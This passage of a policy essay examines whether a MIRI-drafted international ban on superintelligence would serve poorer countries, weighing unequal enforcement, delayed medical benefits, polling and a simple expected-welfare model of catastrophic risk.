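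Under MIRI's draft, the ban would also make poorer states depend on the two powers they have reason to fear. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council governing the treaty, and each could veto its decisions. They might later admit states with significant power or leverage over AI, but Malawi would probably not qualify. Their inspectors could refuse any training run above the lower limit. Each country would have to register its larger groups of chips and get permission from the treaty's technical staff before moving chips to another site.

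Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that it reflects the existing distribution of power. They expect the United States and China to persuade nearly all other countries to join by offering access to AI infrastructure and sanctioning some that refuse. A government such as Ghana's might therefore have little choice about joining. This weakens the idea that poorer states would choose a ban to preserve their independence.

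Enforcement would also be unequal. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for a worldwide ban. Its online supplement, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, accepts that enforcement might require military force and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Threatening Iran is much safer than threatening the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons and would both have a veto under MIRI's draft agreement. If one of them cheated, only the other could realistically stop it, so poorer states might have accepted inspections without getting any protection.

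Bostrom warns that enforcing a ban could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a temporary pause might become permanent. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the monitoring a ban would need, but they think an unregulated race would be worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. For poorer states, the comparison depends on what the enforcers would control. An inspector who can refuse permission for an AI training run in Ghana has much less power over the country than a foreign company that runs its hospitals, banks and electricity grid.

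Poorer states would have the most influence over these terms before the treaty took effect. They could ask for seats on the governing council, guaranteed access to existing models and chips, and an expiry date that gave them another chance to bargain. The expiry date would be the most useful, judging by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Cures that would arrive later

Malaria killed about 600,000 people in 2024, most of them young African children. If superintelligence could have ended malaria, a ban that delayed this by ten years would allow about six million deaths at that rate. A cheap vaccine would be enough to help these children, even if the United States shared no profits from superintelligence with countries like Malawi.

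MIRI's draft is meant to avoid some of this loss by allowing specialised medical AI, with exceptions to the training limit where necessary. AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 learned to predict the shapes of many proteins, took less computing power to train than the draft's lower threshold. Much medical progress could therefore continue, though the United States or China could veto any exception. A general superintelligence might also solve problems that narrow tools could not, such as how to run a clinical trial or a health service much more cheaply.

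Poor people often wait years for new treatments to reach them. Doctors in rich countries began using an effective combination of HIV drugs in 1996. At the end of 2003, about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving it, roughly 2 per cent of those who needed it. More than 20 million receive it today. Access was below the 3 per cent threshold in the calculation for the first seven years, but a permanent ban on developing the drugs would still have been terrible for Africans. However, the drugs did not threaten to kill everyone, and activists, Indian manufacturers and foreign donors had time to widen access.

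### Governments and their people

A government may want a ban for reasons that matter little to its citizens. Ministers would lose influence if foreign powers no longer needed their country's votes or minerals, but many citizens, including most Congolese, never received much in exchange for them. A child who would have died of malaria gains more from a foreign vaccine than she loses from her government's weaker position in trade talks.

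A president might instead oppose a ban because a producer state had promised surveillance systems that would keep the government in power. Citizens would bear the risk of catastrophe and lose their chance of removing the president, while the president kept most of the benefits. Even a unanimous vote against a ban by poorer states would therefore not prove that their people were better off without one.

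Polls give some evidence of public opinion, though mostly about today's AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 80 per cent of Indonesians and 77 per cent of Thais said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos surveyed people online, so its respondents in poorer countries were richer, better educated and more urban than the general population. They may have been the most likely to gain from AI.

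In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that only 12 per cent of Kenyans and 14 per cent of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans. This is a problem for Haggstrom's proposal, because people who have heard little about the technology could hardly give informed consent.

Neither poll covered superintelligence or a ban. In an American survey that FLI published with its statement in October 2025, 64 per cent of respondents said that developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe, or should never build it. People in Indonesia might agree. Someone can like a translation app and still want to stop companies from building something that might kill everyone, particularly if the ban leaves the app available.

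### If nobody can control it

The argument about bargaining power assumes that superintelligence would obey its owners and not destroy them. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* instead assumes that superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it. In that case, its owners would get no lasting advantage, and even North Korea's leaders would have a selfish reason to support a ban. Poorer countries would have the same reason as rich ones, whether or not anyone still needed their workers or minerals.

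In the calculation, a ban is at least as good for poorer countries as going ahead once the risk of catastrophe reaches 90 per cent, even if they are sure of a full share of the benefits. The case for a ban then rests on a danger that all countries share. Promises of access, payments from AI companies and shares in a joint project would not weaken that case, because no one would survive the catastrophe to benefit from them.

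At lower levels of risk, the two arguments can reinforce each other. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* concedes that some government might be reckless enough to build superintelligence if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. A government in Malawi that expected no share of the wealth would face the same 5 per cent risk without any benefit to offset it.

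Suppose every country's welfare is 1 under a ban, and the country that builds superintelligence is certain to reach 10 if nothing goes wrong. If the risk that everyone dies is 20 per cent, the builder's expected welfare is 8, and it would prefer to go ahead at any risk below 90 per cent. An excluded country, whose welfare stays at 1 if nothing goes wrong, has an expected welfare of only 0.8 and would prefer a ban at any risk above zero. A guaranteed 5 per cent share of the gain would raise its expected welfare to 1.16, so a believable promise could persuade it to drop its opposition even though the risk of death would still be 20 per cent.
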